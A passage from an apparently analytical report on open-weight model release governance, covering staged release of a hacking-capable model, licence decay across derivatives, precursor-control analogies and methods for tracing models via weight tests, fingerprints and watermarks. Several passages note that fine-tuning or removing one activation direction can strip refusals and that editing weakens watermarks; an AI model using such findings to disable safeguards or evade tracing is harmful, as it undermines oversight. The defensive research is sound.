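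Nobody has a good measurement of p, the chance that a given recipient leaks the weights, and one leak from LLaMA's recipients isn't enough to estimate it. The formula is more useful for comparing plans than for calculating the risk of a leak. Halving the number of recipients reduces that risk about as much as halving p, and it is much easier to do. Screening that admits thousands of people is best thought of as a way to delay a leak.

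### What Z.AI gained by delaying GLM-5.3

Even a short delay may help if defenders use it. Z.AI announced its GLM-5.3 model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI had trained the model on security tasks, but its model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) states that the model's ability in this area "developed faster than we expected".

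The model card reports a score of 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of developing working attacks on real flaws, up from 24.4 for the previous version. In a separate test with a six-hour limit, the model completed 130 of 869 exploitation tasks, up from 39. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that the model still trailed the leading closed models at turning flaws into attacks but was slightly better at finding flaws.

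Z.AI opened access in three steps. Selected security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, then more people got access through an API, and on 28 August the company published the weights. During the early stage, it limited the most sensitive exploit features to vetted partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, Z.AI's co-author on the risk framework described earlier, said that to his knowledge this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights.

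The benefit to defenders is hard to judge. On the day of the announcement, Z.AI published a record of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. Project maintainers still had to repair them, and two weeks is not long for volunteers with many reports to work through. Because Z.AI announced the length of the delay in advance, the delay looks more like a head start for defenders than a test the model could have failed.

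By 6 September, the *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in the past month, three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantized ones, but nobody could tell defenders from attackers using these counts.

The licence also requires organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion to undergo a security review before they offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Everyone else may host it without a review. Screening hosts is sensible because the model, by KIberblick's account, needs at least 217 GB of memory, so many users will have to rent access. But revenue is a poor guide to risk, because a small provider that doesn't vet its customers would suit an attacker better than a large one with a security department.

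OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The two companies can keep this requirement for as long as they like because they haven't released these models' weights.

### Retraining a model that stays with the provider

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers change a model, which is one of the main benefits of open weights, while the provider keeps the weights. A customer uploads training examples and chooses the training settings, including the loss function, which measures the error that training tries to reduce. The provider runs the training on its own machines, and the customer uses the altered model through an API.

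Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker and recommends it as a stage between ordinary API access and open weights. The provider can monitor use, keep its own safeguards running and close accounts. The company thinks this captures most of the benefits of openness. It has a commercial interest in that view, but the claim is plausible for a business that only wants a model to write in its house style. It is less convincing for a hospital that can't send records to an outside firm, or for someone who needs to work offline.

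Hosted fine-tuning also gives a misuser more options than a plain API. Tse and colleagues note that customers can use it to override a hosted model's safeguards, and that common, harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training by accident. Searching uploads for dangerous text will therefore miss some of the data that weakens safeguards. The provider also needs to test the fine-tuned model, which it can do because the model is still on its machines.

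Some research requires the weights themselves. By studying open models, researchers found that removing a single direction in a model's internal activity can switch refusals off, and that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Thinking Machines proposes giving vetted safety researchers this deeper access before a general release. These researchers could do much of the work on the developer's machines, which would avoid adding to N in the leak calculation. The drawback is that the developer chooses its own critics, and unknown researchers with good ideas may never get access.

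### Who pays for the checks

Lawful users bear most of the burden of screening because they are most of the applicants, and they lose some privacy at each stage. According to the preamble to the European Union rules on explosives precursors, collecting and passing on buyers' details interferes with their right to a private life, so there should be limits on how much data sellers collect and how long they keep it. A model developer that verifies identities should follow the same principles. Otherwise it will accumulate passport scans that would attract thieves, in exchange for a list of users that may never help an investigation.

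Hosted access reveals more about users than a download form does, because the provider may see everything they submit. A law firm that fine-tunes a hosted model on its case files, for example, reveals far more than one that gives an email address and downloads the weights. Providers can reduce the intrusion by deleting ordinary logs quickly and restricting which staff may read them, but they can't detect harmful requests without examining requests in some way.

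Screening can put small laboratories, independent researchers and new companies at a disadvantage. A reviewer with a thousand applications will look for a quick sign that someone is genuine, and the obvious one is an email address from a well-known university, which these applicants don't have. The EU's treatment of farmers is a better approach, because a reviewer there asks whether the buyer does the relevant work, however small the farm. Reviewers deciding who can have a model could likewise accept published code or a reference from another researcher instead of a famous employer.

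These problems are worse for people in poorer countries. A reviewer in California may not know their institutions, and hosted services require a steady connection and an accepted means of payment. Özcan and colleagues cite a GitHub report of a surge in contributors to generative AI projects from Asia, Africa and Latin America, which the report linked indirectly to the availability of open AI tools. Hosted access can also end suddenly. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models to citizens, cutting off foreign users. Downloaded weights keep working even if a government later restricts access. This advantage is smaller for the largest models, because few people own a machine with 217 GB of free memory.

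Developers can limit all these drawbacks by gating fewer models. Özcan and colleagues want a model's openness to depend on how safe its developer has shown it to be. For a model that adds no meaningful risk, a click-through page or an optional mailing list is enough. Identity checks and purpose reviews make sense only for the few models whose early release could do serious harm, and only while the group of recipients is small enough for the weights to stay private.

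### Which stages reveal misuse

A download gate collects information about recipients only before they get the weights, so even a perfect identity check can't show what they do with the model afterwards. With hosted access and hosted fine-tuning, the provider can see the requests people make, the examples they train on, and how they respond when it refuses. Developers who want to learn about misuse before publishing the weights therefore need a hosted stage.

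Vetted partners can discover what a model can do when used skillfully, but vetting is meant to exclude the people most likely to abuse it. A developer can observe how the public misuses a model only once the public can use it. Thinking Machines therefore recommends giving the public monitored access before releasing the weights, so that the developer can study patterns of misuse that might grow once the controls are removed.

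Seeing little misuse during a hosted stage is weak evidence that there will be little after release. A criminal who knows that the weights will be public in two weeks can wait and avoid leaving any record. A developer would learn more from a stage that lasts months, or one whose end depends on the results rather than a fixed date. But defenders and honest users would also have to wait, and a competitor may publish a similar model in the meantime.

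Developers can also keep their hosted version running after they publish the weights. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of comparable hosted systems as an indirect sign of what people do with downloaded models. Careful attackers will have switched to private copies, so this sample will understate serious misuse, but developers can still use it to spot new kinds of fraud or new ways of phrasing harmful requests.

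The list of names from a download gate is most useful for sending warnings. It could also help an investigator, but only if something in the misused copy identifies its original recipient. If the copies are identical, anyone on a list of 10,000 people could be the source, and the culprit may have got the file from one of them without being on the list.

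## Carrying conditions of use from one holder to the next

A developer can choose who receives a model first, but many people will get it, or something made from it, from someone else. Developers try to reach these later users by attaching conditions to the model and asking each recipient to pass them on. Chemical regulators face a similar problem, because a precursor often changes form before it reaches the person who misuses it. American controls on the ingredients of methamphetamine began with bulk powder in 1988 but did not cover the packets of cold tablets sold in pharmacies until 2006.

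### How the controls followed methamphetamine makers from powder to tablets

Illicit laboratories in the United States made most of their methamphetamine from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. Only large industrial plants can produce the two chemicals, so Congress could hope to stop diversion by regulating a small number of suppliers. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, describe how each new law led producers to a source that it didn't cover:

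| Federal law | What it controlled | What producers could still buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine as bulk powder | Finished medicines containing either chemical |
| 1993 | Ephedrine tablets, with closer oversight of suppliers | Pseudoephedrine tablets |
| 1996 | Larger sales of medicines containing the chemicals | The same medicines in blister packs |
| 2000 | Sales above a lower limit of 9 grams | Blister packs, which stayed exempt |
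| 2005 | Retail sales to each customer | Small amounts, through many customers |

Illegal drug makers switched from ephedrine to pseudoephedrine tablets within months. Ephedrine makers had to keep detailed sales records and report their buyers to the Drug Enforcement Administration, but makers of pseudoephedrine pills did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores*. Between August 1994 and June 1995, one family with three shops in southern California sold about 82,000 pounds of pseudoephedrine.

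By 2004, police were reporting more than 24,000 methamphetamine laboratory incidents a year, a count that includes dump sites and seized equipment. Oklahoma restricted retail sales that year, and more than 30 states followed. The federal law of 2005, which took effect in 2006, required shops to keep the medicines behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. It limited each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month. Sellers also had to check the customer's identity and record the sale in a logbook.

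These rules finally covered the product that methamphetamine producers were buying. The earlier exemptions had spared millions of people with colds from showing identification, but they also left the same active ingredient on open sale. DEA now treats ephedrine and pseudoephedrine as controlled precursors both in bulk and in finished medicines, according to its *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Used in Illicit Methamphetamine Manufacture* (2025).

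### What happened when supplies fell

Precursor control had its most dramatic success in mid-1995, when the US government cut off much of the supply of methamphetamine ingredients. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, tracked the drug market and public health before and after the cutoff. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, treatment admissions by 35 percent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 percent. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

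The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests were close to their earlier levels within eighteen months. The changes were so large and abrupt that coincidence is unlikely to explain them, but the study mainly compares one period with another. It therefore gives better evidence that the operation disrupted the market than of why the market recovered.

The retail limits allow a better comparison because states introduced them at different times between 2004 and 2006. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg compared changes in states that had adopted limits with changes in states that had not yet adopted them, allowing for each state's existing trend. They estimate that the limits reduced the number of laboratories by 36 percent. Most of the laboratories that closed were small, so domestic production fell less, by about 25 percent.

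Consumption did not change noticeably. Dobkin and colleagues had no reliable monthly survey of drug use, so they looked at workplace drug tests and hospital records, and found no significant effect in either. The price, adjusted for purity, did not rise. The researchers conclude that people obtained methamphetamine from outside their state, which fits DEA reports that imports from Mexico were growing. Closing the laboratories still prevented harm, because the laboratories caused fires and left toxic waste in homes where children lived.

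### Why electronic sales records did not stop split purchases

The number of laboratory incidents fell to about 7,000 in 2007 and then more than doubled by 2010, according to *Drug Control* (2013), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office. Officials said the number rose mainly because producers had adopted a simpler small-scale method and had begun to send groups of people to buy the legal maximum at several shops each, a practice known as "smurfing". A box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100 to someone collecting them.

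Several states had replaced paper logbooks with a shared electronic system that checked each sale against the customer's earlier purchases and flagged any sale above the limit for the shop to refuse. In 2011, the system blocked 435,406 purchases in 11 states, about three for every hundred it let through. Those states were enforcing the limit on each recorded customer, but customers were working together to get around it.

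Laboratory incidents did not decline in the three states that had used electronic tracking longest. In Kentucky, which began in June 2008, they rose from 442 that year to 1,758 in 2011. Oklahoma and Tennessee, which both began in 2006, also reached their highest counts since the sales restrictions came in. The effect of tracking can't be isolated from these counts, because they depend partly on how consistently police report incidents and because other states changed their laws at the same time. A review by the Tennessee Comptroller (2014) found no conclusive relationship between particular precursor controls and the number of incidents.

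One case shows how little the system could detect. In 2012, police in Tennessee stopped a vehicle and uncovered a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identities over nine months. They had bought 664 grams of pseudoephedrine, and the system had blocked them only once.

Blocking sales also deprived investigators of leads. Police in Indiana and Tennessee told GAO that their older systems let people exceed the limit and then identified them, which could justify a search warrant. Once shops refused sales over the limit, the records showed only legal purchases by the same buyers. Officers still found the records useful when they already had a suspect, because they could receive an alert when that person bought tablets or estimate how much a defendant had diverted.

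Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. Laboratory incidents then fell in both states, and local officials credited the law with much of the decline. But Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found no effect of a prescription-only law on methamphetamine prices. They concluded that such laws can close small laboratories without much effect on use, because production may move elsewhere.

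Much of the production had already moved. GAO reported a DEA estimate that Mexican trafficking organisations made about 80 percent of the methamphetamine Americans consumed. Mexican producers had also found ways round American suppliers. In March 1994, customs inspectors at Dallas/Fort Worth airport seized 3.4 tonnes of ephedrine bound for nonexistent firms in Mexico, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Mexico had no chemical control laws then. When it later restricted pseudoephedrine, large producers turned to other precursors.

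### How a licence is meant to reach a derivative

A model derivative keeps the main capabilities of the original, but the original's conditions of use may not carry over to it. Developers mostly rely on licences to pass these conditions on.

Copyright law normally forbids people to copy or change a work without the owner's permission. A licence gives that permission on certain conditions, and someone who breaks the conditions may be infringing copyright even if they have never dealt with the owner. A US appeals court accepted this argument for open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* in 2008. Copyright can therefore make a condition apply to each new holder of a program without anyone signing a contract.

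Many software licences require only credit and a copy of the licence text. A model developer that wants to forbid people from using its model to make malware or sexual images of children also needs an acceptable use policy. Meta includes one in its Llama licence. The OpenRAIL licences also combine free access with a list of forbidden uses, and they require people who release derivatives to pass the restrictions on.

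Suppose a laboratory publishes a model under an OpenRAIL licence. A company fine-tunes it and publishes the result, and a hobbyist then compresses the company's version to run on a laptop. The company should include the laboratory's restrictions in its own terms, and the hobbyist should do the same. If the company forgets, the hobbyist may never learn that the restrictions exist, and the compressed model will work just as well without them.

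### Why the legal hold is weak

Permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, let people use, change and share a work for any purpose as long as they keep the required notices. They are the most common choice for popular open models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not approve licences that exclude particular fields of use. A developer that adds a list of forbidden uses to Apache 2.0 gives a broad permission in one document and tries to take part of it back in another. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the licence will often prevail over the list.

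Apertus, the Swiss model described earlier, has this problem because it combines a use policy with Apache 2.0. Alibaba publishes a separate usage policy for its Qwen models, most of which also carry Apache 2.0, but the model pages don't mention the policy.

A separate policy can still bind someone as a contract, but only if they agree to it. Clicking "I accept" before a download is reasonable evidence of agreement, while a link at the bottom of a page usually isn't. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a US appeals court refused to hold a customer to website terms that the bookseller had merely linked to. Someone who receives weights from a friend or a file-sharing site may not have seen even a link to the policy.

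Developers may not own a copyright in the weights, because copyright requires a human author and an automated training process sets the weights. No court has settled the question, but Chae and colleagues, drawing on work by the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, think weights are less likely than source code to qualify. If weights don't qualify, people need no copyright permission to copy them, and breaking the licence would not be infringement. The developer would have to rely on contract law, which gives it little power over people who never agreed to the licence.

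It is also unclear which models count as derivatives. Fine-tuning changes the original weights, so the connection is easy to see. Distillation trains a new model on the answers of an old one, and the new model may contain none of the old weights. DeepSeek released its distilled models under the MIT licence and the terms of the other companies' models it had built them from. Anyone who distils one of these models has to work out which of those terms still apply.

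Better drafting would solve some of these problems. Chae and colleagues propose a revised version of Apache 2.0 that explicitly covers models and their outputs, relies on more than copyright, and attaches the acceptable use policy. Their version would remove the contradiction between licence and policy. A developer would still need to find out that someone had broken the terms, identify that person, and sue in a country whose courts would accept the claim.

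### What popular models tell their users

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Almost all had a model card, the page where a developer describes a model, and 85 percent stated a licence. Only 106, or 21.2 percent, cited an acceptable use policy. Permissive licences covered 61.4 percent.

The figure of 21.2 percent leaves out Qwen because its model cards don't cite Alibaba's policy. Qwen made up another 19.2 percent of the sample, so about 40 percent of these models have some policy, whether or not their model cards cite it. The lower figure is more useful for judging whether conditions will be passed on, because a person who fine-tunes a model is unlikely to repeat restrictions that its model card omits.

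More popular models did not have better documentation. The amount of safety information depended mainly on the developer, with Meta and Google providing more than most. This suggests that user demand alone won't improve documentation. The study counted keywords and citations, so it can't show whether anyone read the policies or obeyed them.

People often drop even the simplest conditions. MIT and Apache 2.0 require anyone who redistributes a work to include the licence text and preserve the relevant notices, which usually means copying a file or two. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* checked 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8 percent lacked the full licence text. Only 3.2 percent had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2 percent of the applications on GitHub that used such models.

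The audit then examined applications built on the few models that had complete paperwork. Of 2,104 links from such a model to an application, only 121 (5.75 percent) preserved the model's copyright notice. Large companies' own releases were little better documented. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations on Hugging Face, seven had both the licence text and a copyright notice.

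These were credit and notice requirements, and people might take a ban on harmful use more seriously. But most people in this audit failed to meet the requirements even though they had little reason to evade them. The difference between the two platforms suggests that habit and design are partly responsible. Programmers on GitHub expect to find a licence file in the main folder, whereas publishers on Hugging Face usually only name a licence in the model card.

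### How quickly restrictions disappear

*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on use restrictions. The researchers collected records of all 2,142,823 public model repositories they could list on Hugging Face in October 2025. They used the models' metadata, descriptions and names to identify 1,033,781 links between a model and another derived from it.

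Xu and colleagues then wrote a program to find use restrictions in licence texts. It searched for prohibitions near words for harmful activities, such as malware or surveillance, and for licences known to contain restrictions. They tested it on 200 licences that a person and a language model had also classified. Of the licences it flagged, 96 percent were restrictive, and it found 91 percent of the restrictive ones. They used it to identify 1,916 original models with restrictions and followed their descendants for up to ten steps.

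The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell by half about every 1.31 steps. If h is the number of steps from the original, the fitted curve is

share still showing a restriction = 2^(−h/1.31)

On the fitted curve, about 59 percent of restrictions survive one round of changes, about 35 percent survive two, about 20 percent survive three and about 2.5 percent survive seven. Each round removes roughly two-fifths of the remaining restrictions. The curve fits the overall data closely (R² = 0.98), though the rate of loss varied among model families such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

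A derivative without the original restriction may still clearly state a permissive licence, so a missing restriction doesn't always leave an investigator in doubt. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how many descendants had enough public information for an investigator to determine which terms applied. They counted a model as undecidable if its own licence was missing or if gaps or conflicts among its ancestors made the answer ambiguous. The share that could be decided was 38 percent after one step, 26 percent after six and 9 percent after seven. They call seven steps the "governance horizon" because it is the first point at which at most 20 percent could be decided.

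The 20 percent threshold makes the limit seem more generous than it is. With a threshold of 40 percent, the horizon is a single step. Even for a direct descendant of a restricted model, an investigator is more likely than not to find the public record insufficient.

The 38 percent and the 59 percent after one step are consistent because they measure different things. A model can display a restriction and still be undecidable if the licence of another ancestor is missing. The half-life also counts lines of descent, so a model with several restricted ancestors can count more than once. The horizon counts each model once.

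Xu and colleagues also looked at merged models, whose makers may have to reconcile several licences. When the parent models' licences differed on restrictions, 6.6 percent of the merged models had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5 percent when all the parents whose licences could be assessed were restrictive. The difference is small and may be partly explained by the age of the repositories. Conditions are lost mostly because people state no terms, rather than because they choose looser ones.

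The audit probably understates the problem. Xu and colleagues could trace only derivatives whose parent models they could identify, so they would have missed those whose makers hid the origin. They also excluded repositories with restricted access. However, leaving a restriction off a public page does not cancel any legal duty that already existed. The audit measured what an outsider can establish from the page, which is what a platform's staff or a careful customer would normally have to rely on.

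### Why software licences last longer

Openness alone doesn't explain the loss. Xu and colleagues did a similar study of PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. They started with packages under the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the same terms. They then scored the licences of packages that depend on these, from 0 (permissive) to 1 (as strict as the GPL).

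For software licences, the average score fell from 1 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. The first step weakened the conditions about as much as it did for models, but model restrictions continued to disappear after the software scores had levelled off.

Software packages usually refer to the packages they need instead of including copies of them. A program's installation file names each dependency, and the computer fetches the original package with its own licence. A fine-tuned model is a new set of weights, and its maker has to write the description again. Xu and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to this structure. But the two studies measured different kinds of licence in different ways, so the comparison shows that conditions can last longer in an open system but doesn't prove why.

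### Requiring a declaration or copying the terms automatically

A hosting platform could try to repair the record. Under automatic inheritance, it would fill a missing licence field with the terms of the model's ancestors. Under mandatory declaration, every model would need stated terms, even if none of its ancestors had any. Xu and colleagues simulated both by correcting different shares of the models with missing licences and recalculating the horizon:

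| Share of missing licences corrected | Average horizon with automatic inheritance | Average horizon with mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

The inheritance column uses the strictest terms among a model's ancestors. A version that copied terms only when all the ancestors agreed did almost as well. Neither method works until the platform fills nearly every gap, because some model families have no stated terms to copy. One unresolved ancestor can also leave the terms of every model descended from it uncertain.

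Mandatory declaration does better because it also covers those families, which the simulation labelled "restrictive" by default. At 75 percent, the results ranged from 8 steps to more than 30, depending on which models the platform happened to correct. At 50 percent, mandatory declaration added only one or two steps on average.

The simulation also treats every correction as accurate. In practice, if a platform required a licence before accepting an upload, a hurried publisher might choose MIT from the menu just to finish the upload. The record would look complete but describe the wrong terms. Automatic inheritance avoids careless choices but depends on the publisher naming the right parent. A sensible system would combine mandatory declaration with inheritance by requiring a licence, filling it in from the named parent, and asking the publisher to explain any looser terms.

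Old models are harder to correct than new ones because many publishers will not return to update an abandoned repository, so the platform would need a default label. Labeling them all restrictive might protect the original developers' wishes, but it would also make lawful users wonder whether they could keep using a model that never had any restrictions. "Terms unknown" would be more accurate, though it would not help the original terms reach later holders.

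### People who ignore the terms

Neither system stops a person who has the weights from using them to commit fraud or make abusive images. That person doesn't need to upload a derivative or fill in a form. If they upload a derivative, they can leave out the parent model or name a different one, much as the group in Tennessee gave false names at the pharmacy. Automatic inheritance would then copy the wrong terms, and mandatory declaration would record whatever the uploader chose.

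Conditions of use work best on people who want to obey them and companies with something to lose. A business with a legal department may reject a model if the licence forbids the business's product. A developer can also write conditions for a few identifiable companies, as Moonshot AI does for large hosts in its Kimi K3 licence. These companies have addresses and customers, so a breach is easier to find and a lawsuit is more credible.

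For everyone else, a hosting platform's rules are likely to matter more than the developer's licence. Chae and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask users to acknowledge restrictions before downloading, take reports from the community, and remove models linked to repeated misuse. A platform can act under its terms of service without waiting for a court to decide whether copyright protects weights. It could also remove a model because the uploader falsely declared its parent model, without proving misuse, provided it could identify the real parent without the uploader's help.

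## Tracing a copy or an output back to its model

A hosting platform can't always rely on uploaders to name the parent of a model truthfully. An investigator with a fraudulent email or an abusive image has even less to go on, because nothing in it need mention a model at all. Researchers have developed several ways to identify a model from the evidence itself, and the choice depends on what the investigator has:

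| Question | Evidence available | Main methods | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model does this file descend from? | The weights | Comparing them with the weights of known models | The two models share an ancestor |
| Which model does this service run? | Answers to any prompt the investigator sends | Comparing answers with those of known models; secret prompts planted before release | The service probably runs that model or a derivative |
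| Which model produced this text or image? | The output alone | Watermarks | The output probably came from a marked model or a derivative |

Identifying the model that produced an output is the hardest of these tasks, because an investigator can compare billions of numbers when examining weights but may have only a hundred words when examining an email. It is also often the task that matters most after someone has been harmed.

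Few developers appear to prepare for tracing their models. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for 16 prominent open models and model families and found no mention of tracing methods.

### Comparing the weights of two models

A platform can easily recognize an exact copy of a model by comparing its hash, a short code computed from every byte of the file, with those of known models. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the platform needs another method to recognize modified versions.

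Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they have the same design and learn from the same text. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model still closely resembles its parent. A tester can compare two models layer by layer to measure how closely their weights match.

The tester also needs to know how good a match could arise by chance. The units inside a layer of a neural network have no natural order, and someone can renumber them without changing the model's answers as long as the connections move with them. This allows a simple test:

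1. Measure the similarity between model A and model B.
2. Renumber A's units at random, measure the similarity again, and repeat this T times.
3. Count the number of shuffled versions, k, that match B at least as well as the original did.

If the models are unrelated, A's original order should match B no better than a random one. The chance of a result at least this extreme is then

p = (1 + k) / (1 + T)

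If none of 999 shuffles matches as well as the original, p is 0.001. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), from researchers at Stanford University, applied such tests to all 210 pairs among 21 open models and identified every related pair.

Checking a whole platform is harder than checking one pair. Two million models form about two trillion pairs, so a platform would do better to compare each new upload with, say, the 1,000 most widely used base models. If each comparison had a 1 percent false-positive rate, an unrelated upload would falsely match about ten of them. To keep the chance of even one false match near 1 percent, the platform would have to require p ≤ 0.00001, which takes at least 99,999 shuffles per comparison or a test that calculates p another way.

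Existing methods also work best for models with a single parent. Casper and colleagues report that merged models and models distilled into a different design remain largely unaddressed, and that tracing models whose origin has been deliberately hidden would require more robust methods. Small add-on files are hard to trace because they don't contain the base model's weights. Their dimensions have to fit the base model, which narrows the search, and Mai and colleagues note that training tools often record settings and descriptions of the training data inside the file. It is still unknown whether those records can reliably link a file to a particular community or set of instructions.

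### Identifying the model behind a service

A company that sells access to a model rarely lets outsiders inspect the weights, but a tester can still send the same prompts to the service, the suspected parent model and a group of unrelated models, then compare the answers. Unrelated models often agree on an obvious next word, so a match between the service and the suspected parent is weak evidence until the tester knows how often the unrelated models also match the service.

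Suppose the service's next word matches the suspected parent's on 62 percent of 1,000 prompts, and the closest unrelated model's on 50 percent. If the two counts are independent, the 12-point difference has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so chance alone would very rarely produce such a gap.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tested this approach on more than 600 models. The test found 80 to 90 percent of the true pairs of parent and derivative, and 90 to 95 percent of the pairs it identified were correct. The models had at most about four billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones. The share of correct matches would fall in a search where few of the candidates are related, because more of the comparisons could produce a false match.

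A customer may want to know whether a service runs the exact model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared text from commercial services with text generated using the original weights. It found that 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models produced a detectably different range of answers. A difference doesn't prove bad faith, since a provider may have compressed the model to save money. But the results show that an outsider can sometimes detect an undeclared change without seeing the weights the service runs.

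Developers can make identification easier by planting a fingerprint before release. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers chose a secret prompt and an unusual answer, then briefly trained a model to give that answer to that prompt. Anyone who later suspects that a service runs the model can send the prompt and check for the answer. The researchers tested the method on 11 models. They report that the fingerprints withstood both attempts to guess the prompt and further training that changes only a small share of the weights.

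Using several secret prompts can make false matches very rare. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the planted answer to one prompt, it would have a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of giving the planted answers to five independent prompts. A company that fine-tunes the model can also add its own fingerprint. Models derived from the fine-tuned version should then respond to both sets of prompts, while the original responds only to the developer's, so an investigator can work out which branch a model came from.

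A developer who tests a service with a secret prompt reveals the prompt to that service, which can then block it. A court or platform may also want to see the evidence. Developers therefore need a supply of unused prompts and a dated record showing that they planted them before release. Mai and colleagues add that some fingerprinting techniques for language and image models have proved unreliable and easy to circumvent, and that nobody has studied the reliability of such methods at scale.

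### How the model under Composer 2 came to light

In March 2026, the coding company Cursor released a model called Composer 2. Users found references to Kimi, a family of open models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The leftover name and Cursor's confirmation were enough to identify the original model without a statistical test.

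Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base, a figure also reported in The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). By that estimate, Cursor's own training used roughly three times as much computing as the base model's. Most tests of fingerprints and watermarks involve far less further training, so their results may be weak evidence about a derivative on this scale.

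The discovery also showed that an outsider can identify a base model correctly and still be wrong to allege a breach of its licence. Willison (2026) reproduced a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that the company had used Kimi K2.5 under an authorized commercial partnership, through the hosting firm Fireworks AI.

A model's origin can matter even when its licence terms are met. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Cursor had told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Customers with similar concerns need to know which model a product is built on. Cursor had a reputation to protect and answered questions within days, but a criminal selling access to a modified model could remove the model's name and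 ignore questions.

### Testing a text for a watermark

A watermark is a pattern that readers don't notice but that someone with a secret key can detect. The best-known kind for text works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before the model writes each token, software uses the key and the preceding tokens to select a "green" part of the vocabulary, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The detector later uses the key to reconstruct these selections and counts the green tokens in the text.

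For a text of n words, let G be the number of green words and γ the share that would be green by chance. The detector calculates

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the surplus of green words, and the denominator is the standard deviation expected without a watermark. Suppose half of all words are green by chance and a 200-word text contains 130 of them:

z = (130 − 100) / √50 = 4.24

About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score this high under the usual normal approximation, or about one in 75,000 by an exact calculation.

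That would be strong evidence about one text that an investigator already had reason to suspect. But a platform that checked ten million unmarked texts with the same threshold would expect about 110 false alarms. If it also checked 100 texts from the marked model and the detector caught 90, more than half of the roughly 200 alarms would be against innocent people.

Longer texts help a great deal. The table keeps the share of green words at 65 percent and changes only the length:

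| Words | Green words | z | Chance without a watermark | Expected false alarms in 10 million texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 | 3.00 | About 1 in 740 | 13,500 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.24 | About 1 in 90,000 | 110 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.00 | About 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 |

A short phishing message is therefore much harder to trace than a long article. Editing also makes a text harder to trace. If rewording reduced the number of green words in the 200-word text from 130 to 110, z would fall to 1.41, a score that about 8 percent of unmarked texts would reach.

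These figures assume that the words are independent. A text that repeats a slogan also repeats its green words, which can inflate the score, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated phrase only once. Most research papers on open-model watermarks use a much looser threshold than this example does. They typically report how many marked texts a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1 percent of unmarked ones. At that rate, ten million unmarked texts would produce 100,000 false alarms.

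### Building a watermark into the weights

A company that hosts its own model can run the green-word software on its servers. Someone who downloads a model can leave that software out, so a developer of open weights has to change the weights until the model favours the pattern without the software.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) describes one approach, called distillation. The developer takes a "teacher" model with the green-word software switched on and trains the model it plans to release to copy the teacher's word probabilities. The same count of green words can then detect the watermark.

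Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, start from a different method, GaussMark, which adds a small amount of random noise to selected weights. The noise is the secret key. To test a text, the developer takes the original model and calculates how each selected weight would have to change to make that text more likely. If those changes line up with the secret noise unusually well, the text probably came from the marked model. The score is

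ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ‖g‖)

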